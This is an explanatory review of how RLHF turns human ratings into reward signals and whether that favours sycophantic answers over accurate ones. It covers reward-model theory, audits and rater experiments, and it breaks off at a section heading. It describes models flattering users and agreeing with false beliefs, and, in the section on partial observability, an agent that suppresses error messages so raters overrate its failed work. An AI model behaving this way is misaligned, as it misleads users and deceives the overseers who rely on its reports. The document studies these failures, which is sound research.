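# Can Human Feedback Teach a Model to Prefer Accurate Answers to Socially Preferred Ones? Raters, Their Instructions and the Reward Signal

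## How people's ratings become a training signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. A model trained only to predict text reproduces the errors in that text along with the facts. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) points out that a model should be able to recognise a misconception that half of all people hold, but that nobody wants it to assert the misconception in half of its answers. Developers therefore ask people, known as raters (or, in many papers, labellers or annotators), to compare answers, and they train the model to produce more of the kind that raters prefer. Raters reward accuracy, but also agreement with the user, a warm or confident tone, and conformity to the norms of a group or a company. A single answer often has all of these qualities, but difficulty arises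 when the accurate answer differs from the welcome one.

Suppose a user writes that cracking one's knuckles too much causes arthritis, and asks for a comment. Answer A agrees warmly, praises the user for looking after their hands and advises them to stop cracking their knuckles. Answer B says that the habit does not cause arthritis and that the pop comes from gas in the joint fluid. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) assembled 266 misconceptions, including this one, to see whether people choose the answer that agrees or the one that corrects.

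### From a choice to a score

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives the standard description of the procedure, which OpenAI used to train InstructGPT, a model that preceded ChatGPT. The researchers hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote good answers that GPT-3 was trained to imitate. The contractors then ranked between four and nine model answers to each prompt. A ranking of four answers yields six pairs, and a ranking of nine yields 36. For each pair, the preference data record only the prompt, the two answers and which one ranked higher.

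The rater and the user are different people. InstructGPT's contractors had to infer from the prompt what its writer wanted, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge in the longer version of the paper that the contractors could get this wrong. So a rater's vote for answer A may not reflect their own enjoyment of being told they are right. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, suggest two other reasons for choosing A. The rater may know it is wrong but pick it because it seems more supportive and spares the user embarrassment, or may share the user's misconception and believe A is true.

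Other protocols put the rater closer to the user's position. On Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote between two models' answers, the voters are real users. The crowdworkers behind HH-RLHF, a preference dataset from the AI company Anthropic, had to choose as if they had written the requests themselves. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) concludes that a measured preference depends on who does the rating and what judgement the protocol asks for, as well as on the two answers.

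Raters also disagree. InstructGPT's training contractors agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons, so a pair like A and B may well produce a split vote, and the next step turns such splits into numbers. The reward model is a second network, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number, the score. Developers usually fit it with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952. Write d for the score of A minus the score of B. Then

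P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

which is the logistic function of the score difference. Equal scores mean an even chance. An answer that is one point ahead should win 73% of votes, and an answer two points ahead 88%. The formula also runs backwards: if A wins a share p of the votes, then d = ln(p / (1 − p)). So if 60 of 100 raters prefer the agreeing answer, its score comes out ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.405 higher than the score of the correction.

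The fitting procedure finds this number by minimising a loss, which is the average of −ln(the probability that the formula gives to the rater's choice). With 60 votes for A and 40 for B, the loss is −0.6 ln P − 0.4 ln(1 − P), where P is the predicted probability that A wins. This loss is lowest at P = 0.6, so the best-fitting reward model reproduces the 60–40 split. Adding ten to both scores changes nothing, because only the difference between them matters. The hundred votes on one pair are a simplification, since the same network has to score any answer to any prompt, and it combines what it has learnt from many prompts on which raters compared an agreeing answer with a correcting one.

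This step discards the reasons for the votes. The gap is 0.405 whether sixty of the hundred raters believe the claim about arthritis, or all hundred know it is false and sixty find answer B cold.

### From a score to a trained model

In the last step the developers give the model prompts, score its answers and adjust it so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Ouyang and colleagues used 31,000 prompts here with no human labels at all: the reward model stands in for the raters. The developers try to maximise

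expected score − β × KL(trained model ‖ base policy)

The expected score is the average that the reward model gives to the model's answers. The base policy is the model before this step, which for InstructGPT was the version that imitated the contractors. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the trained model's probabilities for its answers have moved from those of the base policy, and β sets how heavily that movement is penalized. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. A reward model is accurate only for answers like those in its training data, so a model whose answers become very different may get high scores that no rater would endorse. The penalty also keeps the model's answers varied, since without it the model could end up giving a single high-scoring reply.

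On the knuckle prompt, the expected score rises whenever the model shifts probability from B to A. The penalty depends on how far the model moves from the base policy, regardless of which answer is true. Shifting towards A therefore incurs a larger penalty when the base policy almost always corrects the belief than when it already wavers. With a small β, even a modest gap in score can lead to a large difference in behaviour.

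Direct preference optimisation, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, has the same objective but needs no separate reward model. At the optimum of that objective, an answer's score equals β times the logarithm of the factor by which training has multiplied its probability, plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. Substituting this expression into the Bradley-Terry formula cancels the constant and leaves a loss that contains only the chat model and the base policy, so developers can fit the preference data by adjusting the chat model directly. Each record in which A beat B raises the probability of A relative to B, and raises it more when the model currently scores B higher. If 60 votes favour A and 40 favour B, the overall effect is still to favour A. Skipping the reward model saves a good deal of computing but doesn't change which answers the raters preferred.

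### What a rating can carry

A rater can vote for an answer because they believe it is true, because they like it, or because they are following guidelines, the written instructions that tell raters what to reward. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) makes a related distinction between three roles that raters can play. Under "extension", raters apply the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time for. Under "evidence", they supply information about the facts or about what a community thinks. Under "authority", they decide, as a representative sample of the public, how the system should behave.

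The wording of the question influences which role raters take. Among Coyne's examples, raters asked "Which best fits company policy?" are being told to obey, while raters asked whether an output is true, given what they know, are being asked to give evidence. A request to choose the preferred output need not be about any fact. On the knuckle prompt, the same person could pick B as the true answer, A as the nicer one, and, if company policy were to leave medical matters to doctors, a third answer that takes no position on arthritis.

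Instructions often ask raters to judge several qualities at once. InstructGPT's contractors had to ensure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", and Coyne argues that a rater with this brief cannot tell whether to apply company policy, a personal sense of those words or the community's standards. Coyne calls the result fragmentation, meaning a dataset of votes on different questions. Fragmentation may explain part of the disagreement between raters, and it can also hide accurate judgements. Suppose fifty of the hundred raters consider truth, and forty of them choose B, while the other fifty consider kindness and all choose A. A wins 60 to 40, even though four in five of the raters who considered truth chose correctly.

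Developers do draw these distinctions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published after the company withdrew an over-agreeable ChatGPT update, explains that when choosing reward signals the company considers whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and in line with the Model Spec (its published rules for model behaviour), and whether users like them. According to OpenAI, the relative weights of the signals shape the behaviour that training produces. But a company can only reweight signals it has collected separately, and a single overall preference combines truth, liking and obedience.

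### Three kinds of socially preferred answer

People may favour an answer because it agrees with the user, has a style they like, or fits a group's norms, rather than because it is true.

Answer A agrees with the user. Researchers call undeserved agreement sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues define a model as sycophantic when it validates a claim, a preference or a self-assessment that calls for correction, qualification or resistance. If the user had written that knuckle-cracking does *not* cause arthritis, the agreeing answer would have been correct. In their mathematical analysis, Shapira and colleagues likewise count agreement as sycophancy only on prompts that convey a false belief, whether the user states it or implies it through the framing of a question. Sycophancy need not involve a factual claim, however. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) defines *social* sycophancy as excessive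 protection of the user's "face", the image that the user wants to have of themselves. For example, a model might absolve someone of bad behaviour that most readers of the story condemned.

An answer's tone is separate from whether it agrees with the user. Answer B could open with sympathy and still correct the belief, and answer A could be curt. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in model evaluation, warns that an evaluator who scores surface agreement may confuse politeness with endorsement of a false premise. Sharma and colleagues tried to separate these effects statistically. They had a language model compare 15,000 pairs of answers on 23 features, including whether an answer was truthful, polite, friendly, empathetic, persuasive, well structured and consistent with the user's beliefs. They then estimated how much each feature contributed to the human choice with the others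 held constant. Confidence is hard to classify in such a scheme because an accurate answer states its uncertainty correctly. A rater who prefers confident prose will therefore sometimes vote against accuracy without any wish to flatter.

Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure aligned InstructGPT to a specific group of people, mostly their contractors and researchers, and not to human values at large. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* similarly acknowledges that one default personality for ChatGPT cannot capture every preference when 500 million people across every culture use it each week. Many such preferences have no correct answer. Whether an output violates a community's standards of offensiveness depends on what the community thinks, so Coyne considers disagreement among raters part of what developers should measure. The causes of arthritis, however, do not depend on opinion.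 Norms compete with accuracy when they concern factual matters, as when a group treats the claim that cracking knuckles causes arthritis as common sense, or a company prefers its assistant to stay silent on a well-known medical point.

### Where accuracy and approval part

For much of what people ask, raters do not have to choose between accuracy and approval. Users generally want answers that work, and raters mark down errors they can see. When the user is right, an answer that agrees is also accurate. Even when the user is wrong, reward models do not reliably favor agreement. Shapira and colleagues used public reward models to score agreeing and correcting answers to prompts in which the user had the facts wrong. Agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts, and correcting answers scored higher on most of the rest.

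This overlap helps accuracy, but it also makes the preference data ambiguous. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that if most users' claims in a dataset are valid, the data can reward agreement for the right reason and still teach a model that agreement earns reward in general. When the user is right, "be accurate" and "agree with the user" predict the same votes. Only prompts like the one about knuckles separate them, and a large dataset may have few such prompts, or have them mainly in areas where raters cannot check the facts. The overall rate at which raters prefer true answers is therefore a weak guide, since easy cases can dominate it.

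Three kinds of evidence bear on cases where the accurate answer and the socially preferred one differ. Mathematical analysis can give exact conditions under which training increases a preference for agreement, though Shapira and colleagues derive theirs by assuming unlimited preference data and perfect optimisation. In experiments on raters, researchers control the answers and can isolate what people reward, but these experiments don't show how training on those ratings would change a model. Audits of preference data and reward models examine the signal that developers actually use. Because the truth and tone of those answers were not randomly assigned, audits are better at finding correlations than causes.

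Training experiments test the model itself, but usually with only a few models and training recipes. Guideline documents show what companies told raters to reward, which may differ from what the raters rewarded. Experiments that vary the instructions test whether the wording matters. Accounts of deployed systems cover the whole process at full scale, but developers have often changed several things at once, so it is hard to tell which change mattered.

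## Theory: when training enlarges a small preference for agreement

Suppose a base policy endorses the user's belief about knuckle-cracking in 30% of its answers and corrects it in the other 70%. Raters split 60 to 40 in favour of agreement, so every agreeing answer scores 0.405 points more than every correcting one. How often the trained model will agree also depends on how hard the developers push it towards high scores. Shapira and colleagues derive the exact relation and show that training can either increase or decrease agreement. *EvalSafetyGap* notes that their result ties the direction of the change to the bias in the comparison data and does not establish that RLHF amplifies sycophancy in every case.

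### How optimisation reweights answers

Shapira and colleagues start from the standard RLHF objective, the expected score minus a KL penalty. Their β is the reciprocal of the penalty weight that Rafailov and colleagues call β, so a larger value means a weaker penalty and more optimisation pressure.

The policy that maximises this objective multiplies each answer's base probability by e^(βr), where r is the answer's score, and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. If one answer scores a point higher than another, training multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by 2.7 at β = 1 and by 148 at β = 5. In this idealised picture, training makes existing answers more or less common but adds no new ones.

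Agreement therefore spreads exactly when agreeing answers tend to carry larger weights than correcting ones. In the paper's terms, the change in the frequency of agreement equals the covariance between agreement and the weight e^(βr) under the base policy, divided by the average weight. When every answer either agrees or corrects, this reduces to a rule about odds:

odds of agreement after training = odds before × (average weight of agreeing answers / average weight of correcting answers)

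In the example, the odds of agreement before training are 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. Only score differences matter, so the correcting answers can have a score of 0 and a weight of 1. At β = 1, the agreeing answers have a weight of e^0.405 = 1.5, which raises the odds to 0.64, so the model agrees in 39% of its answers. At β = 5, the weight is 1.5 to the fifth power, about 7.6, and the model agrees 76% of the time, although the raters' preference is still 60 to 40.

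*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) studies a related distortion. If 51% of raters prefer one of two answers and developers maximise the score without a penalty, the trained model gives that answer every time. Adding the KL penalty doesn't make the model reproduce the raters' proportions either, even with a perfect reward model, because the result also depends on the base policy's probabilities. The paper proposes a different penalty that makes the model's answers match the split among raters. This is an attractive goal for questions of taste, but on the knuckle prompt it would make the model assert the misconception 60% of the time.

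Developers can also apply pressure without further training by using best-of-N, which draws N answers from the base policy and keeps the one with the highest score. Only the ranking of the scores affects which answer is kept. If a share U of the base policy's answers score no higher than a given answer, selection multiplies that answer's probability by N × U^(N−1). With N = 4, the top answer becomes four times as likely and the median answer half as likely. In the example, every agreeing answer outranks every correcting one, so the selected answer agrees unless all N draws are corrections. At N = 4, the selected answer agrees 76% of the time, even if the gap in score is only a thousandth of a point.

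### From raters' votes to the reward gap

When optimisation pressure is weak (small β), e^(βr) is close to 1 + βr, so comparing average weights amounts to comparing average scores. Agreement then rises if the reward gap is positive and falls if it is negative. Optimisation can amplify such a gap but cannot create one, so Shapira and colleagues trace the gap to the votes.

Only the votes on mixed pairs matter, which contain one agreeing answer and one correcting answer. The share of raters who prefer the agreeing answer in each mixed pair can be converted to log-odds, just as 60% became 0.405. If the Bradley-Terry formula describes the raters exactly, the average of these log-odds over mixed pairs drawn from the base policy equals the reward gap.

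A positive average means that raters favour whatever the user believes, rather than one side of a debate. The average can be positive both for a user who thinks knuckle-cracking is harmful and for one who thinks it protects the joints, so balancing a dataset between opposing opinions will not remove this preference.

Real votes may not fit Bradley-Terry, since raters can prefer one answer to a second and the second to a third in proportions that no set of scores reproduces. Shapira and colleagues bound the damage. Let ε be the reward model's average error in predicting the votes on mixed pairs, and suppose that all the true and predicted vote shares lie between δ and 1 − δ. Then the reward gap is at least

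average log-odds − ε / (δ(1 − δ))

If no split is more lopsided than 90 to 10, average log-odds of 0.405 guarantee a positive gap as long as the average error stays below about 3.6 percentage points. Larger errors can make the gap negative. In a counterexample with four answers, the average log-odds are +0.316, but the fitted reward model has a gap of −0.066.

### Why the upper tail decides

Averaging log-odds is not the same as counting votes. Suppose nine tenths of the agreeing answers win 60% of their comparisons with corrections. The remaining tenth praise the user so extravagantly that they win only 1%. Agreeing answers still win 54% of mixed comparisons overall. But a win rate of 1% corresponds to log-odds of −4.595, so the reward gap is

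0.9 × 0.405 + 0.1 × (−4.595) = −0.095

Raters choose agreement more often than not, yet corrections have the higher average score. Shapira and colleagues prove that this can happen at any overall win rate for agreement below 100%.

Under weak pressure, the negative gap lowers agreement as expected, but only from 30% to 29.96% at β = 0.05. At β = 1, agreement rises to about 37%, and at β = 5 to 75%. The reversal comes from the exponential weight, which can shrink towards zero but never below it. At β = 1, the extravagant answers already have a weight of only 0.01, so a still lower score would make almost no difference. The other agreeing answers have a weight of 1.5, which brings the average for agreement to 1.35, against 1 for corrections. The switch from falling to rising agreement happens at a β just below 0.1.

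High scores have no such limit, so as β grows, the best answers increasingly outweigh all the others, until the outcome depends on whether the very highest scores belong to agreeing or correcting answers. Best-of-N is even less sensitive to rare failures, because the margin by which an answer loses has no effect. Even with N = 2, agreement in this example rises from 30% to 47%.

The upper tail can also help accuracy. In another of the paper's constructions, all agreeing answers score 1, most corrections score 0, and a few corrections score much higher. Suppose one correction in ten scores 5. The average score then favours agreement by half a point, and at β = 0.05 agreement rises slightly to 30.5%. At β = 1 it drops to 7%, because the highest-scoring corrections now have a weight of 148. The scores raters give the best corrections can therefore matter more than the average score they give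 corrections.

These calculations assume that the average weight is finite. If the scores are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve, the average weight is infinite at every β above zero. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) examines reward models with heavy-tailed errors and concludes that the KL penalty does not protect against them.

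### When the base policy is sure of the fact

Let p be the share of the base policy's answers that agree. The change in agreement is then

p(1 − p) × (average weight of agreeing answers − average weight of correcting answers) / overall average weight

The factor p(1 − p) is largest when the base policy is evenly split and close to zero when it almost always gives the same verdict. If the base policy agrees only 1% of the time, reweighting has hardly any agreeing answers to promote, so the same 0.405-point advantage at β = 1 raises agreement only to 1.5%, compared with the nine-point rise from 30%.

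Strong pressure weakens this protection, raising the 1% to 7% at β = 5. Because p is how often the model agrees after the user has stated the belief, a model that answers a neutral question correctly but wavers when the user suggests something else is not protected. If the base policy nearly always agrees, the same factor slows improvement, since even a reward that favours correction has few corrections to reinforce.

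### How often public reward models favoured agreement

The theory does not establish how common positive gaps are in practice. To measure them, Shapira and colleagues used factual questions from an evaluation set by Sharma and colleagues. Most came from TriviaQA and from TruthfulQA, a collection of questions that invite common misconceptions. In some prompts the user suggests a wrong answer, for example by asking whether muscle can turn into fat and adding "I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure." In others the user challenges an answer the model has already given.

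For each prompt, the researchers used the same model to generate 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers. For the agreeing answers, they gave it a background instruction to support the user's stance without admitting that the stance could be wrong. For the correcting answers, the instruction was to put factual accuracy first. Three public reward models, trained on human comparisons and with 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, then scored all 128 answers.

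The reward gap was positive on roughly 30–40% of prompts, with slightly higher rates when the user challenged the model's answer. The three reward models gave similar results despite their difference in size. Scores unrelated to agreement or correction would produce a positive gap about half the time, so these reward models favoured correction more often than chance. On the majority of prompts, where the reward favoured correction, the theory predicts that weak optimisation will make the model less sycophantic. Sycophancy could still rise on average if large gaps on the minority outweigh small ones on the majority. This is especially likely if the base policy's responses vary most between agreeing and correcting on the minority.

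The two background instructions changed the tone of the answers as well as their stance, and Shapira and colleagues did not control for length or emotional warmth. They acknowledge that part of the measured gap may be a reward for encouraging prose. Some of the prompts were also not about facts. In one example, the user asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue, so there is no error to correct. In one of the prompt templates, the user suggests the right answer.

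In a second test, the researchers divided the prompts by the sign of the gap and ran best-of-N on answers from a different model, a version of Llama 3 that had not yet gone through RLHF. As N grew, the selected answers agreed with the user more often where the gap was positive and less often where it was negative. This result is partly built into the design, because the same reward model measured the gap and picked the answers. Still, it shows that a gap measured on one model's scripted answers carries over to another model's ordinary answers, and that the upper tails did not overturn the prediction in either group as a whole.

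The researchers also compared the Llama model with a publicly available RLHF version, which was more sycophantic over the full set of prompts even though most prompts had a negative gap. They had not trained that version against the reward models they measured, so its behaviour is weak evidence about the effect of those gaps.

### A penalty on agreement

Developers who cannot remove the bias from the votes could correct the score instead. Shapira and colleagues look for the policy that stays as close as possible, in KL divergence, to the one that ordinary RLHF would produce, on the condition that it agrees with a false belief no more often than the base policy did. They prove that only one policy meets this description. Developers can reach it by running ordinary RLHF with an amount λ subtracted from the score of every answer that agrees with a false belief, where

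λ = (1/β) × ln(average weight of agreeing answers / average weight of correcting answers)

or zero if this expression is negative. In the simple example λ is 0.405 at any level of pressure. In the example with the extravagant answers it is zero at β = 0.05, 0.30 at β = 1 and 0.38 at β = 5, so developers who increase the pressure have to recalculate it. With the penalty in place at β = 1 or β = 5, agreement returns to 30%. The penalty stops training from making sycophancy worse but leaves whatever the base policy already had. Calculating λ for every prompt would be expensive, so the paper also proposes a single value for all prompts that contain a false belief. That version holds down only the average rate of agreement, and the rate on individual prompts can still rise.

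Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with this penalty, but they point to an earlier experiment in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (Papadatos and Freedman, 2024). It used a linear probe, a simple classifier applied to a reward model's internal activations, to give each answer a sycophancy score, and then subtracted a multiple of that score from the reward. The task was to comment on poems that the user claimed to like or dislike. A sycophantic model praises a poem more when the user claims to like it.

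The experiment used best-of-N selection with N up to 32. With UltraRM, a reward model trained on a mix of human and AI-generated preferences, ordinary selection made the comments more sycophantic as N grew, while the penalised reward made them less so. With Starling-RM, a smaller model trained only on AI-generated preferences, ordinary selection already reduced sycophancy, and the penalty reduced it further. Papadatos and Freedman suggest that Starling-RM's data may have contained less human bias, or that the model was too small to learn to favour sycophantic answers, but their comparison cannot separate these explanations. Because a comment on a poem has no single correct version, the experiment shows that a penalty can reduce flattery but not that it makes factual answers more accurate.

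The penalty requires a reliable detector of agreement, which is hard to build. Users often imply a belief without stating it, and an answer can endorse one through selective framing, so soft endorsement is hard to tell from neutrality. Optimisation will then push the model towards forms of agreement that the detector misses. The penalty must also not apply to agreement with users who are right. When Papadatos and Freedman trained their probe only on questions of opinion, it classified any agreement as sycophantic, which would have penalised a model for agreeing that the earth is round. They had to add examples that marked agreement with a correct user as acceptable. The penalty in the theory likewise applies only to agreement with false beliefs, so developers need some way to check the facts, and with a reliable one they could reward accuracy directly.

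### Idealisations and an untested conjecture

Shapira and colleagues assume unlimited comparisons, perfect optimisation and a reward model that can assign any score to any answer. Real systems meet none of these conditions, and a real training run may stop well short of the policy that the exponential formula describes. The results about votes and penalties also treat agreement as all or nothing, although a real answer can agree in part. The best-of-N formula does not depend on exact optimisation, and it describes the selection precisely for a given reward model.

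Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that raters who judge answers to their own prompts will produce more sycophantic reward models, and more sycophantic trained models, than people who rate answers to someone else's prompts. This is because an answer that corrects the user's misconception also corrects the rater when they are the same person. They did not test this, but one could give both groups the same prompts and answers and compare their votes on mixed pairs. Even if the conjecture is right, having different people write the prompts and rate the answers would help less with common misconceptions, which independent raters are likely to share. It also would not change the votes of raters who know the belief is false and want to spare the user embarrassment.

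### When raters see only part of the work

A rater who neither enjoys agreement nor shares the user's mistake can still reward the wrong answer if they cannot see some of the evidence. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analyse raters who want good work but observe only part of what the model did. For example, a ChatGPT user may give a thumbs-up without seeing the web pages that the model read.

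In their model, the rater sees some evidence, forms a belief about what really happened, and votes according to how good they expect the work to be given that belief. Standard RLHF treats these votes as if the rater had seen everything, so even with unlimited comparisons it learns how good the work looks to the rater and selects the policy whose work looks best.

The paper's main example is an agent that installs two pieces of software while the rater reads only the log. Installing the first piece alone is worth 1 point. If the agent also tries the second, the total is 11 when the installation succeeds and −4 when it visibly fails. The agent can suppress error messages so that a failed second installation leaves the same log as not trying it. The rater would object to a concealed failure, which is worth −5 in the version the researchers simulated.

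Suppose the log shows nothing about the second piece and the rater thinks concealment is as likely as not. The rater then values the work at 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−5) = −2. A visible failure gets −4, so concealing failures gets a better rating than reporting them, and training favours an agent that suppresses its error messages. This holds until the rater puts the probability of concealment above five in six. Lang and colleagues call the result *deceptive inflation*, meaning that the trained policy makes the rater overestimate its work more than the truly best policy would, and gets a higher rating.

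Making raters more suspicious does not always help. In another example, the rater is too quick to assume that a silent log means no work was done. The agent then switches on detailed logging, which the rater does not want to read, to prove that it completed the installation. Lang and colleagues call this *overjustification*, because the agent does worse work overall to avoid being underrated. They prove that if the evidence raters see is a fixed function of what happened, and the policy that looks best differs from the one that is best, the policy that RLHF selects must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The argument also applies to direct preference optimisation, which trains the model on the same votes.

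These examples concern software, but a factual question can have the same structure. A rater who doesn't check citations may find an answer about knuckles equally good whether it cites a real study or an invented one. If an honest statement that the evidence is limited looks weaker than the invented citation, the feedback rewards the invention, even though the rater cares only about truth. Collecting more votes from raters who also don't check citations would measure that impression more precisely but wouldn't correct it.

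Developers could in principle allow for what raters cannot see by modelling what raters believe when they see each piece of evidence. Lang and colleagues tried this in four small simulated cases. Standard RLHF found the best policy in none of them. A version given the simulated rater's exact beliefs found it in three, though the researchers put one of those down to luck. In the fourth case, the votes were compatible with several sets of values, and more votes could not have shown which set was the rater's. With real raters, developers would also have to estimate those beliefs, which differ from person to person. The researchers also mention the more direct alternative of combining cheap ratings based on partial evidence with some expensive ones from people who have seen everything.

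## Experiments on raters: what people reward when they compare answers

Raters may choose answer A on the knuckle prompt for different reasons. One cannot tell that its claim is false. Another could have found out in a minute but didn't look it up. A third knows that A is wrong but chooses it because it is kinder. Expertise or better evidence would help the first rater, and more time and a reason to use it would help the second. Neither would change the third rater's vote, but asking only which answer is more accurate might.

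### What lowers a quality score

In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had two groups of crowdworkers judge the same 900 outputs. One group gave each output an overall score from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. The other group checked for ten kinds of error, such as refusing a reasonable request, going off topic or stating something false. The outputs were news summaries, product descriptions and answers to how-to questions. Most came from four language models, and the rest were reference texts from the datasets.

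The researchers then used a regression to estimate how much each kind of error lowered the overall score. Refusals lowered it most. Factual errors and inconsistencies with the request, such as a summary that changes what the article said, lowered it much less. Harmful content and poor grammar had no measurable effect, but fewer than 1% of outputs contained them.

Raters may care about factual errors even though these errors carry little weight in their overall scores. They can only mark an answer down for an error they have noticed, and the overall scores don't record what each rater noticed.

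A poor general impression can also make an answer seem false. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues included some answers that a model had written for a different prompt. Being irrelevant doesn't make an answer less true, and the instructions asked crowdworkers to judge facts regardless of the request. The crowdworkers still marked these answers as factually wrong more often. The researchers suspect that people first form an opinion of the whole answer, which then affects how they judge its individual qualities. If so, raters may also judge a correction to be less true because it seems cold.

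People's stated values reveal little about what they will reward. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analysed PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023 in which 1,396 people first stated their priorities and then rated 29,347 answers from 21 models. On average, participants rated the importance of "factual and informative" answers at 88.7 out of 100, just behind helpfulness at 89.6. The survey did not ask about length. Yet among answers to the same prompt, length had the strongest association with ratings of any feature the researchers measured. A one standard deviation increase in length was associated with a rating 5.6 points higher on a 100-point scale, compared with 3.7 points for relevance to the prompt. Refusals and disclaimers were associated with ratings 2.1 points lower.

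Preferring longer answers is not necessarily a mistake, since a longer answer may contain more of what the person wanted. But participants also perceived longer answers as more factual, while the density of names and numbers in an answer was almost unrelated to how factual they thought it was. The researchers did not check whether the answers were true, so their results show which cues people associate with factuality, but not how reliable those cues are.

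Chen and colleagues also tested whether people who cared more about a quality rewarded it more. They found no reliable link when they measured the qualities from the text, for example by counting names and numbers as a sign of factual content. But people who gave a quality higher priority did give higher ratings to models that other participants perceived as strong on it. This suggests that people try to reward the qualities they say they value, but end up rewarding the impression of them. For factuality, that impression may come partly from length.

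### Factual errors in confident answers

Tone is another such cue, and Hosking and colleagues tested its effect in a second study with 1,500 outputs. They gave the models hidden instructions to answer assertively or cautiously, or in complex or simple language. Different groups of crowdworkers then rated overall quality, looked for errors, and judged how assertive and complex each output was. Because the instructions could also change how many errors the models made, the researchers carefully checked 300 of the outputs themselves. The table gives the share of outputs each group marked as factually wrong, excluding refusals.

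| Hidden instruction | Marked by crowdworkers | Marked by the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Sound cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Sound assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Use simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Use complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

The crowdworkers missed most of the errors. They also marked cautious outputs as wrong three times as often as assertive ones, although the researchers found about twice as many errors in the assertive outputs. Cautious outputs tended to be shorter and so made fewer claims that could be wrong. The exact rates are uncertain, because the researchers checked only about 60 outputs per instruction and acknowledge that their own ratings are not strictly unbiased, but the gap between 2% and 25% is too large to be due to chance.

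Across the outputs, overall quality had a correlation of 0.68 with assertiveness and 0.53 with complexity. Raters may have rewarded a confident tone, but the correlation with assertiveness has other possible explanations. The assertiveness scores came from people who had read the outputs, and a good answer may have struck them as more assertive because it was good. Length could also have raised both scores, since cautious outputs tended to be short and raters preferred longer ones until they became repetitive. The researchers controlled the hidden instructions, but these changed what the models claimed as well as how they phrased it. To isolate the effect of tone, researchers would have to write assertive and cautious versions of the same claims and show each version to different raters.

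At the same quality score, Llama 2 13B Chat, which Meta had trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than the other models, and Cohere's Command 52B sounded less assertive. Hosking and colleagues treat this as preliminary evidence that RLHF increases assertiveness more than quality. The models differ in many other ways, but Command's scores at least show that an answer can earn a good rating while sounding less assertive.

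### Expressions of uncertainty

An accurate answer sometimes has to express uncertainty. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) searched four preference datasets for phrases that express uncertainty, such as "I'm not sure", or stress certainty, such as "I'm 100% certain". Expressions of uncertainty appeared in 4.47% of the preferred texts and 5.02% of the rejected ones. Emphatic certainty was also slightly less common in the preferred texts, at 2.72% against 2.95%. In direct comparisons, plain statements did better than either. Raters therefore seem to penalise uncertainty without rewarding emphatic certainty.

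These differences are small, and the hedged answers may have lost because they were wrong more often. When Zhou and colleagues gave nine language models multiple-choice questions, the models' hedged answers were right 32% of the time, compared with 53% for answers that expressed certainty. If hedged answers in the preference data were also wrong more often, raters who cared only about truth would have voted against them too. The datasets cannot show how raters would have judged the same answer without the hedge.

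A reward model trained on the datasets favored plain openings over hedged ones much more strongly than raters did. It gave plain openings such as "It's" an average score of 4.03, openings that stressed certainty 0.82, and hedged openings −1.86. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the 5.89-point gap between plain and hedged openings implies that the plain one would win 99.7% of votes. However, Zhou and colleagues scored only the opening words, and these scores may not carry over to complete answers.

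Hedges can be useful even if raters mark them down. In another experiment, Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people questions about obscure capital cities, along with the opening of an AI's answer, and asked them whether they would rely on the AI or look the answer up. People relied on the AI about 90% of the time when the opening stressed certainty and about as often when it was plain, so they treated an answer without a hedge as a confident one. When the opening was hedged, they chose to look the answer up about 90% of the time.

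Further groups of 25 saw complete answers and received feedback over 50 rounds. When the AI hedged all of its wrong answers and none of its correct ones, participants soon learnt to rely on 99% of the confident answers and about 1% of the hedged ones. Another group saw five confident but wrong answers in the first 20 rounds, and made the right decision only 86% of the time in the later rounds, when the AI's hedges were reliable again. People who had instead seen five correct answers with needless hedges recovered to 98%. Unwarranted confidence therefore did more lasting harm than unwarranted doubt, yet the reward model's scores would encourage the confidence.

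In an experiment by Kim and colleagues, summarised in *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026), hedges such as "I'm not sure" made users' own answers more accurate. The hedges also lowered users' confidence in the model's answer and their willingness to act on it.

The usefulness of hedges depends largely on whether they fall on errors. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes a turn-by-turn task that people carried out with an AI. When the researchers placed hedges only on turns where the AI was wrong, people accepted 34% of those turns instead of 59%, and their acceptance of correct turns hardly changed. When the AI's own estimate of its uncertainty determined the placement, 13 of 42 hedges fell on correct turns. Acceptance then dropped by about 16 points on the errors that the AI had hedged and 18 points on correct turns, though neither change was statistically significant.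 Raters who have read many misplaced hedges have some reason to distrust them. Like the capital-city experiment, this one measured reliance, so it does not show whether raters would score answers with well-placed hedges higher.

### Agreement with the user

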